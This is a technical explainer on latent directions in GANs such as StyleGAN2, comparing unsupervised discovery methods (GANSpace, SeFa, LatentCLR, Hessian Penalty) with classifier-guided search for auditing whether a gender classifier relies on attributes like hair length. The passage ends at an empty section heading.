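# Unsupervised GAN latent directions versus classifier-guided direction search

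## What is a latent direction, and what does it mean for a classifier to rely on an attribute?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of its labels, such as "cat" or "dog". Developers make one by training a neural network on labeled pictures. Training adjusts a very large number of internal weights, but the trained network contains no list of the visual features its predictions depend on. A gender classifier may respond to face shape, as its developers intended, and also to hair length.

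Researchers can use an image generator to check whether a classifier relies on an attribute such as hair length. If they generate the same face with short, medium and long hair and leave everything else unchanged, the classifier's outputs show whether hair length affects the prediction. They can produce such a series with a latent direction, which is a list of numbers that changes the picture in one respect when added to the generator's input. Some researchers find these directions without the classifier and test them on it afterwards, while others use the classifier's output to guide the search from the start. The two approaches can find different attributes for the same generator and classifier.

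Gender here means the gender a viewer perceives in an image. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) makes this explicit, because a generated face does not belong to a real person.

### From random numbers to a face

Much of this work uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives an image, either a real one from the training collection or one from the generator, and returns the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two, improving the discriminator at telling real from generated images and the generator at causing it to fail. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator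 to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Write D(x) for the discriminator's output on image x, and G(z) for the image that the generator makes from the random numbers z. The quantity at stake is then

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average. Training pushes D to raise this quantity and G to lower it. In the ideal case the contest ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and D returns 1/2 for every image. The procedure needs no labels for hair, age or expression.

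The list of numbers z is the latent code of the image. Neighboring codes tend to give similar images. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues checked this for a GAN trained on celebrity portraits in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation* (2019). They took the codes of generated faces that a classifier had labeled as smiling and drew new codes from the straight lines between them. The classifier labeled 98% of the new faces as smiling too.

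An edit changes the image G(z) to G(z + i·d), where d is the latent direction and i is a number between −1 and 1 that sets the strength. Suppose d stands for hair length and z gives a woman with shoulder-length hair. At i = 0.5 her hair is longer, at i = −1 it is short, and the images in between form a traversal. The same d should also lengthen the hair of any other generated face, unlike retouching, which changes only one picture.

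Attributes such as hair length often vary approximately along a straight line in a GAN's latent space, although this is an empirical finding that GAN training does not guarantee. A flat boundary can then separate the latent codes of long-haired faces from those of short-haired ones, and the direction for hair length is perpendicular to that boundary. Denton and colleagues fitted such boundaries using 800 latent codes of faces with each attribute and 800 without it.

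### Z space, W space and StyleSpace

Many of the face experiments use StyleGAN or its successor, StyleGAN2. Karras, Laine and Aila presented StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Both generators have three latent spaces in which a researcher can look for directions.

Z space holds the input noise, 512 random numbers drawn from a fixed distribution. Karras and colleagues explained why attributes cannot separate fully there, using masculinity and hair length as an example. Each combination of attributes must take up a share of Z that matches its share of the training data, so if the training photographs include no long-haired men, that combination gets no part of Z. The mapping from Z to images then has to curve to close the gap, and a straight path that starts at a short-haired man and lengthens the hair is liable to end at an image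 of a woman.

A small eight-layer network converts each code in Z into a code in W, which is a new list of 512 numbers. Because W does not have to follow any fixed distribution, this conversion can undo much of the curvature. Karras and colleagues measured how well flat boundaries separate the values of 40 facial attributes, with a lower score meaning better separation. When they put the eight-layer network in front of a traditional generator, the score was 170.29 in Z and 6.52 in W.

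StyleSpace is the space of style parameters, which each layer of the generator computes from the W code. In StyleGAN2, each parameter controls a single channel of that layer. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, counted 9,088 of these channels in a model that makes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Turning one channel up or down is a move along a latent direction, often one with a narrow effect. Around the ear, for example, they found separate channels for its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. They also compared Z, W and StyleSpace on a disentanglement score, which reaches its maximum of 1 when every coordinate captures at most one attribute. Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and StyleSpace 0.75. The score covers only the 31 attributes that ready-made classifiers could label often enough in the generated faces. It also measures only single coordinates, so a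 clean direction in W that combines many coordinates does not raise W's score.

### Entanglement

A direction that changes several attributes at once is entangled. When Balakrishnan and colleagues first built a hair-length direction for StyleGAN2, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They removed this unwanted change by making the direction perpendicular to the boundary directions of the other attributes they had annotated. However, lengthening a man's hair still often added a beard, perhaps because long-haired men in the training photographs tend to have facial hair. Denton and colleagues found the same problem in an older type of GAN, where a direction for heavy makeup sometimes removed a beard or changed the length of the hair.

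A traversal that changes hair and beard together is a seriously flawed test of the gender classifier, because if the classifier's output shifts, either change could be the cause.

### Reliance as an intervention

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, supplied the vocabulary for stating what such a test is after. The target attribute is the one that the classifier is meant to predict, here gender. Changing it ought to change the output, so a response to it reveals no bias. A biased attribute is any other attribute whose change alters the prediction, as hair length does in the example. Their criterion is

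P(t | I(b = b1)) ≠ P(t | I(b = b2))

Here t is the classifier's prediction of the target attribute, b is the biased attribute, and b1 and b2 are two different values of b, such as short and long. I(b = b1) and I(b = b2) are counterfactual images of each other, meaning that they differ in b but match in everything else, including the target attribute. If the classifier returns "female" with probability 0.95 for a woman with long hair and 0.70 for the same woman with short hair, it relies on hair length, even though the predicted label is the same. Li and Xu consider even a shift from 1.00 to 0.90 worth knowing about.

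The criterion describes the classifier, not people. Cutting someone's hair does not change their gender, so if a gender classifier's output changes when the hair gets shorter, its developers may want to remove that dependence.

A single pair of images says little about a classifier in general, so researchers average over many. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

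E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The "do" comes from causal inference and means intervening to set C to a value, instead of selecting images in which C already has that value. Opposite effects cancel in a signed average. If longer hair raised the probability of "female" for half of the faces and lowered it equally for the rest, the average would be zero even though hair length affected every prediction.

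Goyal and colleagues used a simple data set to show why the intervention is necessary. Each image contained one bar, which the classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. Of the horizontal bars, 90% were red, and of the vertical bars, 90% were green. With enough training data, the classifier nevertheless ignored color. Its prediction stayed the same when the experimenters switched only the bar's color. TCAV, a method that estimates a concept's importance from example images and the classifier's gradients, gave color a score of 1.0 for the same classifier, which misrepresented a strong correlation in the training data as reliance on color.

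Hair length and gender raise the same problem in real photographs. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) reports that the Watson classifier correctly classified 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. The gap suggests that the classifier may rely on hair length, but short-haired and long-haired women in a photo collection may also differ in other ways. The researchers did not test the hypothesis by editing hairstyles because they saw no good way to do so without changing the rest of the face.

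Balakrishnan and colleagues used generated faces to test how hair length, skin tone and gender affect gender classifiers. They made 1,000 sets of eight images, varying these three attributes within each set, and had people annotate every image to correct for unintended changes. After they removed images that were unrealistic or ambiguous or showed children or teenagers, 5,335 remained. The two classifiers, which they had trained themselves, misclassified women as male more often when the women had shorter hair, which directly supports the running example. Skin tone had a negligible effect, although both classifiers had done markedly worse on dark-skinned women in a standard set of parliamentary portraits. Hair length and skin tone are correlated in those portraits, so an effect of hair can look like an effect of skin.

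Their evidence on men's hair length and on skin tone is weaker than their evidence on women's hair. Hair length made almost no difference for men, but longer hair came with beards, which may have hidden an effect. For skin tone, the generator tended to add earrings when it turned dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women. Nobody had annotated the earrings, and the classifiers could have used them to get those faces right.

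A more familiar way to explain a classifier is a heatmap, which marks the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that heatmaps cannot display attributes like size or color, which have no location of their own. They cannot display lighting for the same reason. A heatmap can mark the hair as important without showing whether its length, color or shine affected the prediction.

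### Where the classifier enters

The classifier under study can enter at three stages, and the label "unsupervised" or "classifier-guided" does not fully settle which.

The classifier may be used only at the end, to score directions that already exist. Both Denton and colleagues and Balakrishnan and colleagues did this, but they derived their directions from human-supplied attribute labels, so the directions were not unsupervised. Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided taking labels from a trained classifier because its biases would affect the directions. Unsupervised directions, such as principal components of the latent codes or eigenvectors of the generator's weights, are found without labels, and the classifier then scores them in the same way.

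The classifier can also guide the search. Li and Xu keep the generator and the classifier fixed and adjust the direction step by step until the prediction varies strongly along the traversal. Their method still uses some labels, because it needs a direction for the target attribute to steer away from. *GANalyze* (2019), an earlier related work that doesn't study bias, uses GANs to show what makes a picture more or less memorable, a property that models can predict but people struggle to define.

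A classifier can be used as early as the generator's training. StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style*, feeds the classifier's output into a StyleGAN2 during training and penalizes images that lose the information the classifier uses. After training, it scores individual StyleSpace channels by their effect on the classifier's output. The same study includes a variant that applies this scoring to a standard StyleGAN2 and uses the classifier only in the scoring step.

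| Design | Classifier shapes the generator | Classifier shapes the direction | Classifier scores finished directions | Attribute labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from human labels | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupervised directions | No | No | Yes | No |
| Channels of a standard StyleGAN2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Direction optimized against the classifier | No | Yes | Not required | For the target attribute, to avoid rediscovering it |
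| StylEx | Yes | No, it uses single channels | Yes | No |

"Unsupervised versus guided" therefore covers several different comparisons. If someone compares principal components in the W space of a standard generator with StylEx, and only StylEx finds the classifier's dependence on hair length, the result could be due to differences in the generator, the latent space or the kind of direction. To isolate the effect of the search, an experiment has to hold the generator, the latent space and the classifier constant and vary only how the direction is obtained.

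## How are directions found without the classifier?

A researcher can move a face's latent code in infinitely many directions in StyleGAN2's 512-dimensional W space. Most of these directions make poor tests of a gender classifier, because a random direction tends to change pose, hair and lighting together. An unsupervised method therefore needs a rule for choosing directions using the generator alone. The best-known methods, from 2020 and 2021, look for directions along which latent codes vary most, directions that the generator's weights amplify most, directions whose effects a second network can tell apart, or directions whose effects do not depend on one another.

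None of these rules uses the classifier under study, so a face generator yields the same list of directions whether the classifier predicts gender or age.

### Principal components of the latent codes

Principal component analysis, or PCA, describes the shape of a cloud of data points. It returns the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread among all those perpendicular to it, and so on. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used it to rank directions in latent space. For StyleGAN, they draw many random codes z, pass each one through the eight-layer network to get its W code w, and run PCA on the W codes. The first principal component is the unit vector v that maximizes

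Var(vᵀw)

which is the variance of the codes' positions along v. Each later component maximizes the same quantity among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. With the components as the columns of a matrix V, an edit changes the code w of an image to

w′ = w + Vx

where x lists how far to move along each component. A user who varies only the third entry of x gets a traversal along the third component.

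The same procedure would be useless in Z space. There, z comes from a distribution with equal spread in every direction, so vᵀz has the same variance for every unit vector v. Any order that PCA returned would reflect only which codes the researcher happened to draw. W codes vary more in some directions than in others because the eight-layer network stretches the distribution unevenly.

BigGAN, a GAN that makes images of the 1,000 object classes in the ImageNet photo collection, has no W space. Härkönen and colleagues therefore run PCA on the activations of an early layer, which are the numbers that the layer passes on to the next one. They then translate each component back into a direction in Z. If x_j is the position of image j along a component and z_j is the image's latent code, the matching latent direction is the vector u that minimizes

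Σ_j ‖u·x_j − z_j‖²

This step is ordinary linear regression. GANSpace used BigGAN's first linear layer, where the spread first becomes uneven, and found that it gave more useful directions than later layers. A recent survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), still describes GANSpace with these two procedures.

GANSpace returns a ranked list of unnamed directions, so someone has to look at the traversals and decide what each one shows. On StyleGAN2 faces, the first component changed gender fairly cleanly, while the second mixed gender with head rotation. In every model Härkönen and colleagues examined, only about the first 20 components made large changes to viewpoint and layout. The first 100 were enough to describe the overall look of an image. The remaining 412 made subtle but perceptible changes, and a classifier could depend on any of them.

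To check whether the order was meaningful, they fixed the first eight coordinates of a generated cat and randomized the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance and the background varied. When they fixed the coordinates along eight random directions instead, almost everything changed.

StyleGAN feeds the W code into each layer separately, so a user can apply a component to only some layers. The component that mixed gender with head rotation produced a relatively pure rotation when Härkönen and colleagues applied it to only the first three layers. Other components, also restricted to certain layers, changed hair color or the height of the hair above the forehead. These edits are useful for testing a gender classifier, but a person had to choose the layers by trial and error.

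Some entanglement remained even after this. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth, and making a car sportier put it on an open road, probably because the training photographs combine these features. Some edits also failed on certain groups, such as adding makeup, which worked on female-presenting faces but had little or no effect on male ones. A researcher could not use that direction to test how a gender classifier responds to a man wearing makeup, because the generator would produce hardly any such images.

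### Eigenvectors of the generator's weights

It is also possible to get directions without drawing any latent codes. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, compute them from the generator's weights with a method they call SeFa, short for semantic factorization. It relies on the fact that most GANs begin by applying an affine operation to the latent code, which multiplies the code by a matrix of weights A and adds a constant vector b:

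y = Az + b

Moving the code by an amount α along a unit vector n gives

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The added term αAn does not contain z, so at this stage the edit has the same effect on every image. The length of An determines how large that effect is. If An is zero, the edit leaves the image exactly as it was. SeFa looks for the opposite extreme:

maximize ‖An‖² subject to nᵀn = 1

The standard way to solve such a problem is to subtract a multiple λ of the constraint and set the derivative to zero. This gives

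AᵀAn = λn

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, the directions that this matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ shows that λ equals ‖An‖², so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the best direction. Shen and Zhou take the eigenvectors with the next-largest eigenvalues as further directions.

For example, suppose a latent code has two numbers, and A multiplies the first by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. A step of length 1 changes y by 3 along the first coordinate, by 1 along the second, and by about 1.97 along a diagonal such as (0.6, 0.8). SeFa returns the first coordinate, then the second.

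In StyleGAN, the latent code in these formulas is the W code, and A contains the weights a layer uses to turn that code into style parameters. The user can stack the matrices of all layers, or of a few, before computing the eigenvectors. The computation takes less than a second per model. Shen and Zhou found that in a car model, the bottom layers mostly controlled rotation, the middle layers shape, and the top layers color.

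SeFa assumes that a large change after the first operation leads to a large change in the finished image, but the remaining layers can weaken or cancel the first change. Shen and Zhou had ten annotators judge the top 50 directions from the bottom layers of a model that generates anime faces. They found only 12 that obviously changed the content and 12 that were semantically meaningful.

A more serious gap appeared when Shen and Zhou searched for eyeglasses in ProGAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, trained on celebrity portraits. They edited 2,000 images along each direction and used an attribute predictor to measure what changed. The direction they listed for eyeglasses had the same scores as their gender direction. It raised the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46, but the eyeglasses score by only 0.09. A method that learns directions from attribute labels raised the eyeglasses score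 by 0.24. Shen and Zhou's explanation was that the presence of eyeglasses is not a large variation, so it does not meet SeFa's objective. A gender classifier could still rely on eyeglasses. The failure is specific to the generator, since Shen and Zhou removed eyeglasses from photographs with SeFa directions in StyleGAN.

### When SeFa and GANSpace give the same directions

SeFa looks different from GANSpace because it needs no samples, but the two are closely related. Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, argued that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights. If one treats the rows of A as data points, PCA returns the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix

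C_A = (A − ⟨A⟩)ᵀ(A − ⟨A⟩) / (d − 1)

where ⟨A⟩ contains the mean of each column and d − 1 is a constant that does not affect the eigenvectors. SeFa uses AᵀA, which differs in that it does not subtract the means. When the column means are close to zero, the two sets of directions almost coincide.

For GANs without a W space, there is also a direct link to PCA on the activations, which is the version of GANSpace that Härkönen and colleagues used for BigGAN. The covariance of z is the identity matrix there, so the covariance of y = Az + b is AAᵀ. Now take any SeFa direction n, for which AᵀAn = λn. Multiplying both sides by A gives

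AAᵀ(An) = λ(An)

The vector An is therefore a principal component of the activations y, with variance λ. The regression step that maps it back to Z space returns a multiple of n. With enough samples, GANSpace applied to the first affine layer finds the same directions as SeFa, in the same order.

Zhang and Schomaker compared GANSpace, SeFa and PCA on the weights, using DiverGAN, a GAN that makes images from text descriptions. They ran GANSpace on 10,000 sets of first-layer activations. The leading components from the three methods produced almost identical edits of birds and everyday scenes, though some edits ran in the opposite direction. They judged the similarity only by eye, on a few examples.

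The link does not hold in StyleGAN's W space, where GANSpace's directions depend only on how the W codes spread out, while SeFa's depend only on the weights that turn those codes into style parameters. The two methods can therefore list different directions for the same face generator, and a researcher who tests a classifier with only one list may miss an attribute that the other contains.

Both methods also return components that are only uncorrelated, meaning they have no linear relation. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components that are statistically independent, which is a stronger requirement. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace produced a wide range of high-quality edits but that the edits could be highly entangled. Replacing PCA with ICA improved their quality and disentanglement.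 Zhang and Schomaker applied ICA to the weights instead. Two judges compared the results with SeFa's on 100 generated faces and preferred the ICA directions for changing smiles and hair.

### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, learn a whole set of directions by trial and error. They keep the generator G fixed and train two things together. One is a matrix A (unrelated to SeFa's), whose K columns are the directions. The other is a network they call the reconstructor, which looks at an image before and after an edit and predicts which direction produced the change. Each training step works as follows:

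1. Draw a latent code z, a direction number k from 1 to K, and a step size ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate the original image G(z) and the edited image G(z + ε·a_k), where a_k is column k of A.
3. Give both images to the reconstructor, which returns a predicted direction number k̂ and a predicted step size ε̂.
4. Adjust both the reconstructor and A to reduce the loss L_cl(k, k̂) + λ·L_r(ε, ε̂).

L_cl measures the error in the direction number, and L_r, weighted by λ = 0.25, measures the error in the step size. If two directions both lengthen the hair, the reconstructor will confuse them, and training makes them more distinct. In a model of handwritten digits, one direction initially changed which digit appeared, but by the end of training it mainly changed the stroke thickness.

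Two safeguards stop the method from lowering the loss with uninformative directions. A very long vector can turn every image into nearly the same picture, which is easy to recognize. Voynov and Babenko therefore give every column of A length 1, and in some experiments also make the columns perpendicular. The loss term for the step size has a similar purpose. When they removed it, some directions collapsed different images into one.

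Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision rated the directions, giving a 1 to any that worked consistently across images and changed a single, easily interpreted factor, and a 0 to the rest. For handwritten digits, learned directions averaged 0.47 and random ones 0.06. For celebrity portraits, the averages were 0.30 and 0.29, so training made the directions hardly any easier for people to interpret. It did make them much easier for the reconstructor network to tell apart, with the network recognizing 90% of the learned directions and 60% of the random ones.

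The number of directions also matters. In BigGAN, raters judged about 5 of 15 directions interpretable, compared with about 83 of 120. The reconstructor can easily tell a small set of directions apart even when they are entangled, so training it does little to disentangle them. Larger sets often contain duplicates, but they also contain directions that researchers might not have thought to look for. One such direction in BigGAN removes an image's background, which would be useful for checking whether an object classifier relies on the background.

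Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, also reward directions that are easy to tell apart, but they need no reconstructor. They apply each of K edits to a small batch of latent codes and record the activations of a chosen layer inside the generator. Subtracting the activations of the unedited code leaves the change that the edit caused. If f_i^k is the change that edit k causes in image i, the loss for that edited image is

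−log [ Σ_{j≠i} exp(sim(f_i^k, f_j^k)/τ) / Σ_j Σ_{l≠k} exp(sim(f_i^k, f_j^l)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is high when two changes point the same way, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs. The numerator compares the effects of the same edit on different images, and the denominator compares the effects of different edits. The loss is low when an edit changes every image in the same way and has a different effect from all other edits. Training 100 directions in StyleGAN2 took about 12 minutes because the comparison uses activations instead of finished images.

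LatentCLR can also learn edits that are not strictly latent directions. In its simplest form, it adds the same vector to every latent code. In two more flexible forms, a matrix or a small neural network computes a different vector for each code. The neural-network version found three different kinds of smile, but it lacks the convenience of a single vector that describes the edit for all faces.

### Penalizing interactions between coordinates

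Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, start from a different idea of what a good set of directions is. Changing one coordinate of the latent code should have an effect that does not depend on the values of the others. The Hessian matrix of second derivatives expresses this. For a generator with a single output number G, its off-diagonal entries are

H_ij = ∂²G / ∂z_i∂z_j, for i ≠ j

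If H_ij is zero everywhere, z_j does not affect how z_i changes the output. Suppose the brightness of a pixel is z₁·z₂. Then H₁₂ is 1, and raising z₁ brightens the pixel if z₂ is positive and darkens it if z₂ is negative. If the brightness is instead z₁² + 3z₂, H₁₂ is 0 and neither coordinate's effect depends on the other. The penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. For an image, Peebles and colleagues compute the penalty for each number in the output and take the largest value.

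Computing all these derivatives during training would be slow. Instead, they draw random vectors v whose entries are 1 or −1 and use the identity

Var(vᵀHv) = 2 Σ_{i≠j} H_ij²

They estimate each vᵀHv from three images, the original and two that lie a small step ε away in opposite directions:

vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε²

Two random vectors are typically enough for a usable estimate.

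This method, unlike the others, usually changes the generator. Peebles and colleagues add the penalty to the generator's training loss, or use it to fine-tune an already trained GAN, so that the coordinates of the latent code become useful directions. They also used the penalty to find directions in BigGAN, and researchers later used it as a baseline for classifier-guided search.

One test used a ProGAN trained on a mixture of 50,000 photographs and 50,000 line drawings of shoes. After fine-tuning with the penalty, one coordinate switched the image cleanly between drawing and photograph, always at the value zero. No single coordinate had done this before fine-tuning. In another test, the training images showed a simple object that varied only in color, shape, and horizontal and vertical position. Of the 12 latent coordinates, 6 ended up with almost no effect on the image. Deactivating coordinates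 is one way to satisfy the penalty, because a coordinate that has no effect cannot interact with another.

In their results for scenes with two objects, one coordinate changed the colors of both, although the colors varied independently in the training images. The penalty does not prevent this because it only discourages one coordinate from altering the effect of another.

### What the criteria reward

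The methods differ in what they measure and in whether they need training.

| Method | What a direction scores well for | What the search needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | High variance of latent codes or early activations | Random codes | Ranked, perpendicular components in W, or regressed directions in Z |
| SeFa | Large change after the first affine operation | The weights only | Ranked, perpendicular directions |
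| Voynov and Babenko's method | Edits that a reconstructor can identify from the images | Training of the directions and a reconstructor | An unranked set of K directions |
| LatentCLR | Edits with consistent and distinct effects on activations | Training of the directions | K directions, or K edits that vary with the code |
| Hessian Penalty | Effects that do not depend on other coordinates | Usually training or fine-tuning of the generator | Latent coordinates that serve as directions |

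An entangled direction can score well on all of these criteria. For example, a direction that lengthens a man's hair and always adds a beard may account for a lot of variance. The reconstructor can identify it as easily as a change of hair alone, and it counts as consistent under LatentCLR's loss. The Hessian Penalty also stays low as long as the beard grows in the same way whatever the other coordinates are. Disentanglement therefore has to be tested on the finished directions.

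### Comparisons of image quality and entanglement

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with GANSpace on StyleGAN faces. Image quality was nearly the same. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), was 7.36 for SeFa and 7.43 for GANSpace. They expected this, since both methods edit images from the same generator in the same way. SeFa did somewhat better when an attribute predictor measured the edits, scoring 0.38 against 0.33. Users chose SeFa 59% of the time when asked which method did a better job of changing a given attribute.

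Yüksel and colleagues got a less favorable result for SeFa on StyleGAN2. They tried to remove smiles from 500 generated faces with an average smile score of 0.74. GANSpace lowered the average to 0.05 and LatentCLR to 0.11, while SeFa lowered it only to 0.50. The three methods performed similarly for age and lipstick. Step sizes are not directly convertible between the methods, so SeFa may have done worse on smiles because its steps were too short. The scores also measure only whether the intended attribute changed, so they do not measure entanglement.

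Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, asked people directly about entanglement to compare GANSpace and SeFa with single channels in StyleSpace. Their method for selecting these channels shifts each one up and down for 128 random codes and measures how visibly the image changes. It groups channels that alter the image in similar places, then picks channels one by one, giving less weight to each further channel from the same group. More than 300 channels affect the hair alone, and without this reduction in weight, the top 25 channels covered only two regions of the image. The selection uses no attribute labels, but for large face models, a segmentation network that marks regions such as hair and ears helps sort the groups.

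In the user study, 25 participants looked at the top ten edits from each method and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Method | Latent space | How disentangled | How meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | W | 2.46 | 3.45 |
| SeFa | W | 2.91 | 3.26 |
| Selected style channels | StyleSpace | 4.32 | 4.20 |

The style channels have a large advantage, but this does not show that the selection method is better than PCA or SeFa, because the channels come from a different latent space. Simsar and colleagues attribute the gain in disentanglement to that space, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' scores for the two spaces. A single channel is also not enough for a complex change such as aging, which involves white hair, wrinkles and glasses.

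Neither GANSpace nor SeFa is clearly better. SeFa's edits seemed less entangled to participants, but GANSpace's seemed more meaningful. All three comparisons come from teams proposing their own methods, and none of them measured how a classifier under study responded to the edits.

### Learned directions in chest scans

Most of these experiments used faces, animals and everyday objects. Medical images are more alike and the data sets are often smaller, so it was unclear whether unsupervised discovery would work on them. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) tried Voynov and Babenko's method on chest CT scans of 1,010 patients, split into 246,016 slices. They trained a GAN and a variational autoencoder, another kind of image generator, each with a latent code of 32 numbers, and searched for 32 or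 100 directions.

They reported eight consistent directions, for width, height, size, rotation, vertical position in the image, thickness, breast size and position along the length of the body. Moving along the last direction produced the slices above or below the original, so both generators had learned some of the body's three-dimensional structure even though they were trained only on individual slices.

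A more accurate reconstructor again did not always produce directions that were easier for people to interpret. With 100 directions in the GAN, a larger reconstructor identified 95% of the edits and a smaller one 93%, but the smaller one led to more directions that were easy to interpret. Directions required to be perpendicular were more entangled than directions required only to have length 1.

The scans came from diagnostic examinations and lung cancer screening, but none of the eight directions describes a lung nodule or any other sign of disease. This may be partly because the first author, who had no formal training in reading medical images, named the directions from a handful of examples. A radiologist might have recognized more. The images were also only 128 by 128 pixels, so small findings would cover few pixels. The directions for breast size and body position could still be useful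 for testing a lung disease classifier, because its predictions should not depend on either attribute.

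## How does a classifier pick from a ready-made list of directions?

Unsupervised methods give a researcher a list of directions but don't show which ones affect the gender classifier's output. To find out, the researcher generates a few hundred faces, edits each one along every direction, and compares the classifier's output before and after each edit. The directions that change the output most are candidates for biased attributes. Their ranking depends on how the researcher combines the changes into one score per direction and on how far each edit moves the latent code.

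### Scoring rules

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, before it returns a probability. With two labels, a logit ℓ corresponds to the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5. Logits have no upper or lower limit, while probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1.

The simplest rule averages the signed changes. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, defined it as the score sensitivity of a classifier f to an edit d:

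S(d) = E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

Denton and colleagues tested a smile classifier whose output lay between 0 and 1. Their score is a signed average of the changes in output between the original and edited images, so it can be close to zero even when the classifier responds to the edit, because increases and decreases cancel. Their claim that the score is close to zero only if the classifier doesn't respond to the edit is therefore too strong.

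Total variation avoids this problem by ignoring signs. Li and Xu compute it from a traversal of N images. If p_i is the predicted probability for image i, the total variation is

(1 / (N − 1)) · Σ |p_{i+1} − p_i|

and they average it over many traversals. The score also counts movement back and forth. Predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a total variation of 0.2, while predictions of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.6, even though both traversals start and end at the same values.

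The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes after the edit. It is easy to interpret, but it does not count changes that stay on one side of the decision threshold, such as a drop in the classifier's score from 1.00 to 0.90.

These rules can lead to entirely different choices of direction. Suppose a researcher tests three directions on four faces that the classifier labels male. The changes below are in the "female" logit, and a rise of 0.8 is enough to flip any of the four labels.

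| Direction | Change for each face | Signed mean | Mean absolute change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0, 0 | **1.0** | 1.0 | 25% |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **100%** |
| C | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | **3.0** | 50% |

Direction A ranks highest by signed mean, although it affects only one face. C ranks highest by mean absolute change, which is what total variation measures when a traversal has just two images. B ranks highest by flip rate because its effect, though small, is enough to change every label. C flips only two faces because it pushes the other two further toward "male".

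Switching from logits to probabilities can also change which direction is picked. If all four faces start at a logit of −0.8, or a probability of 0.31, A raises the average probability by 0.16 and B raises it by 0.21, so B now has the higher signed mean. A's one large change takes a face from 0.31 to 0.96, and the probability has little room to rise beyond that. *Explaining in Style* uses logits for its scores, while Li and Xu use probabilities, so their scores are not comparable.

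The mean absolute change is the best measure of whether an attribute affects predictions at all, because increases and decreases in the prediction cannot cancel out. However, it is never negative, so a direction that merely disturbs the image at random still gets a positive score. A researcher can estimate this noise by scoring random directions the same way.

### Step length

Suppose one direction adds glasses. At a step of 1 the glasses appear and the logit rises by 0.9, but at a step of 3 they are only slightly thicker and the total rise is 1.0. Another direction lengthens the hair and raises the logit by 0.4 per unit. The glasses direction therefore ranks first at a step of 1, by 0.9 to 0.4, but the hair direction ranks first at a step of 3, by 1.2 to 1.0. The flip rate would separate the two only at the shorter step, where just the glasses direction exceeds the threshold of 0.8, because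 both exceed it at the longer step.

Using the same step size for every direction biases the comparison, because W codes vary more along some directions than others. If their standard deviation is 10 along one component and 0.5 along another, a step of 3 is 0.3 standard deviations along the first and 6 along the second. The generator has almost never received codes that extreme, so the image may be distorted, and the classifier may respond to the distortion. Scaling each step by the standard deviation along its direction avoids this, but makes edits along low-variance directions very small.

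Total variation also depends on the number of steps. Li and Xu used 6 images between −3 and 3 for faces and 20 images between −2 and 2 for simple objects. A prediction that rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 has a total variation of 0.12 over 6 images and 0.03 over 20, because the formula divides the same rise by more intervals. Researchers can therefore compare scores only within one setting. Repeating the ranking at several step lengths also helps, because a direction that ranks first at only one length is a weak candidate.

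### Keeping the target attribute from winning

The direction that most changes a gender classifier's output is likely to be the one that changes gender. None of the scoring rules excludes this trivial solution.

Before scoring a ready-made list, Li and Xu removed the direction closest in angle to the target attribute's direction, which they had fitted using labels. They then computed the average total variation for each remaining direction and reported the one with the highest value as the biased attribute.

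This requires labels, which the method otherwise does not need. It also removes only one direction, although several on the list may change gender. If a researcher removed only GANSpace's first component for StyleGAN2 faces, the second could still be selected because it mixes gender with head rotation, and the classifier would then appear to depend on pose.

### AttFind

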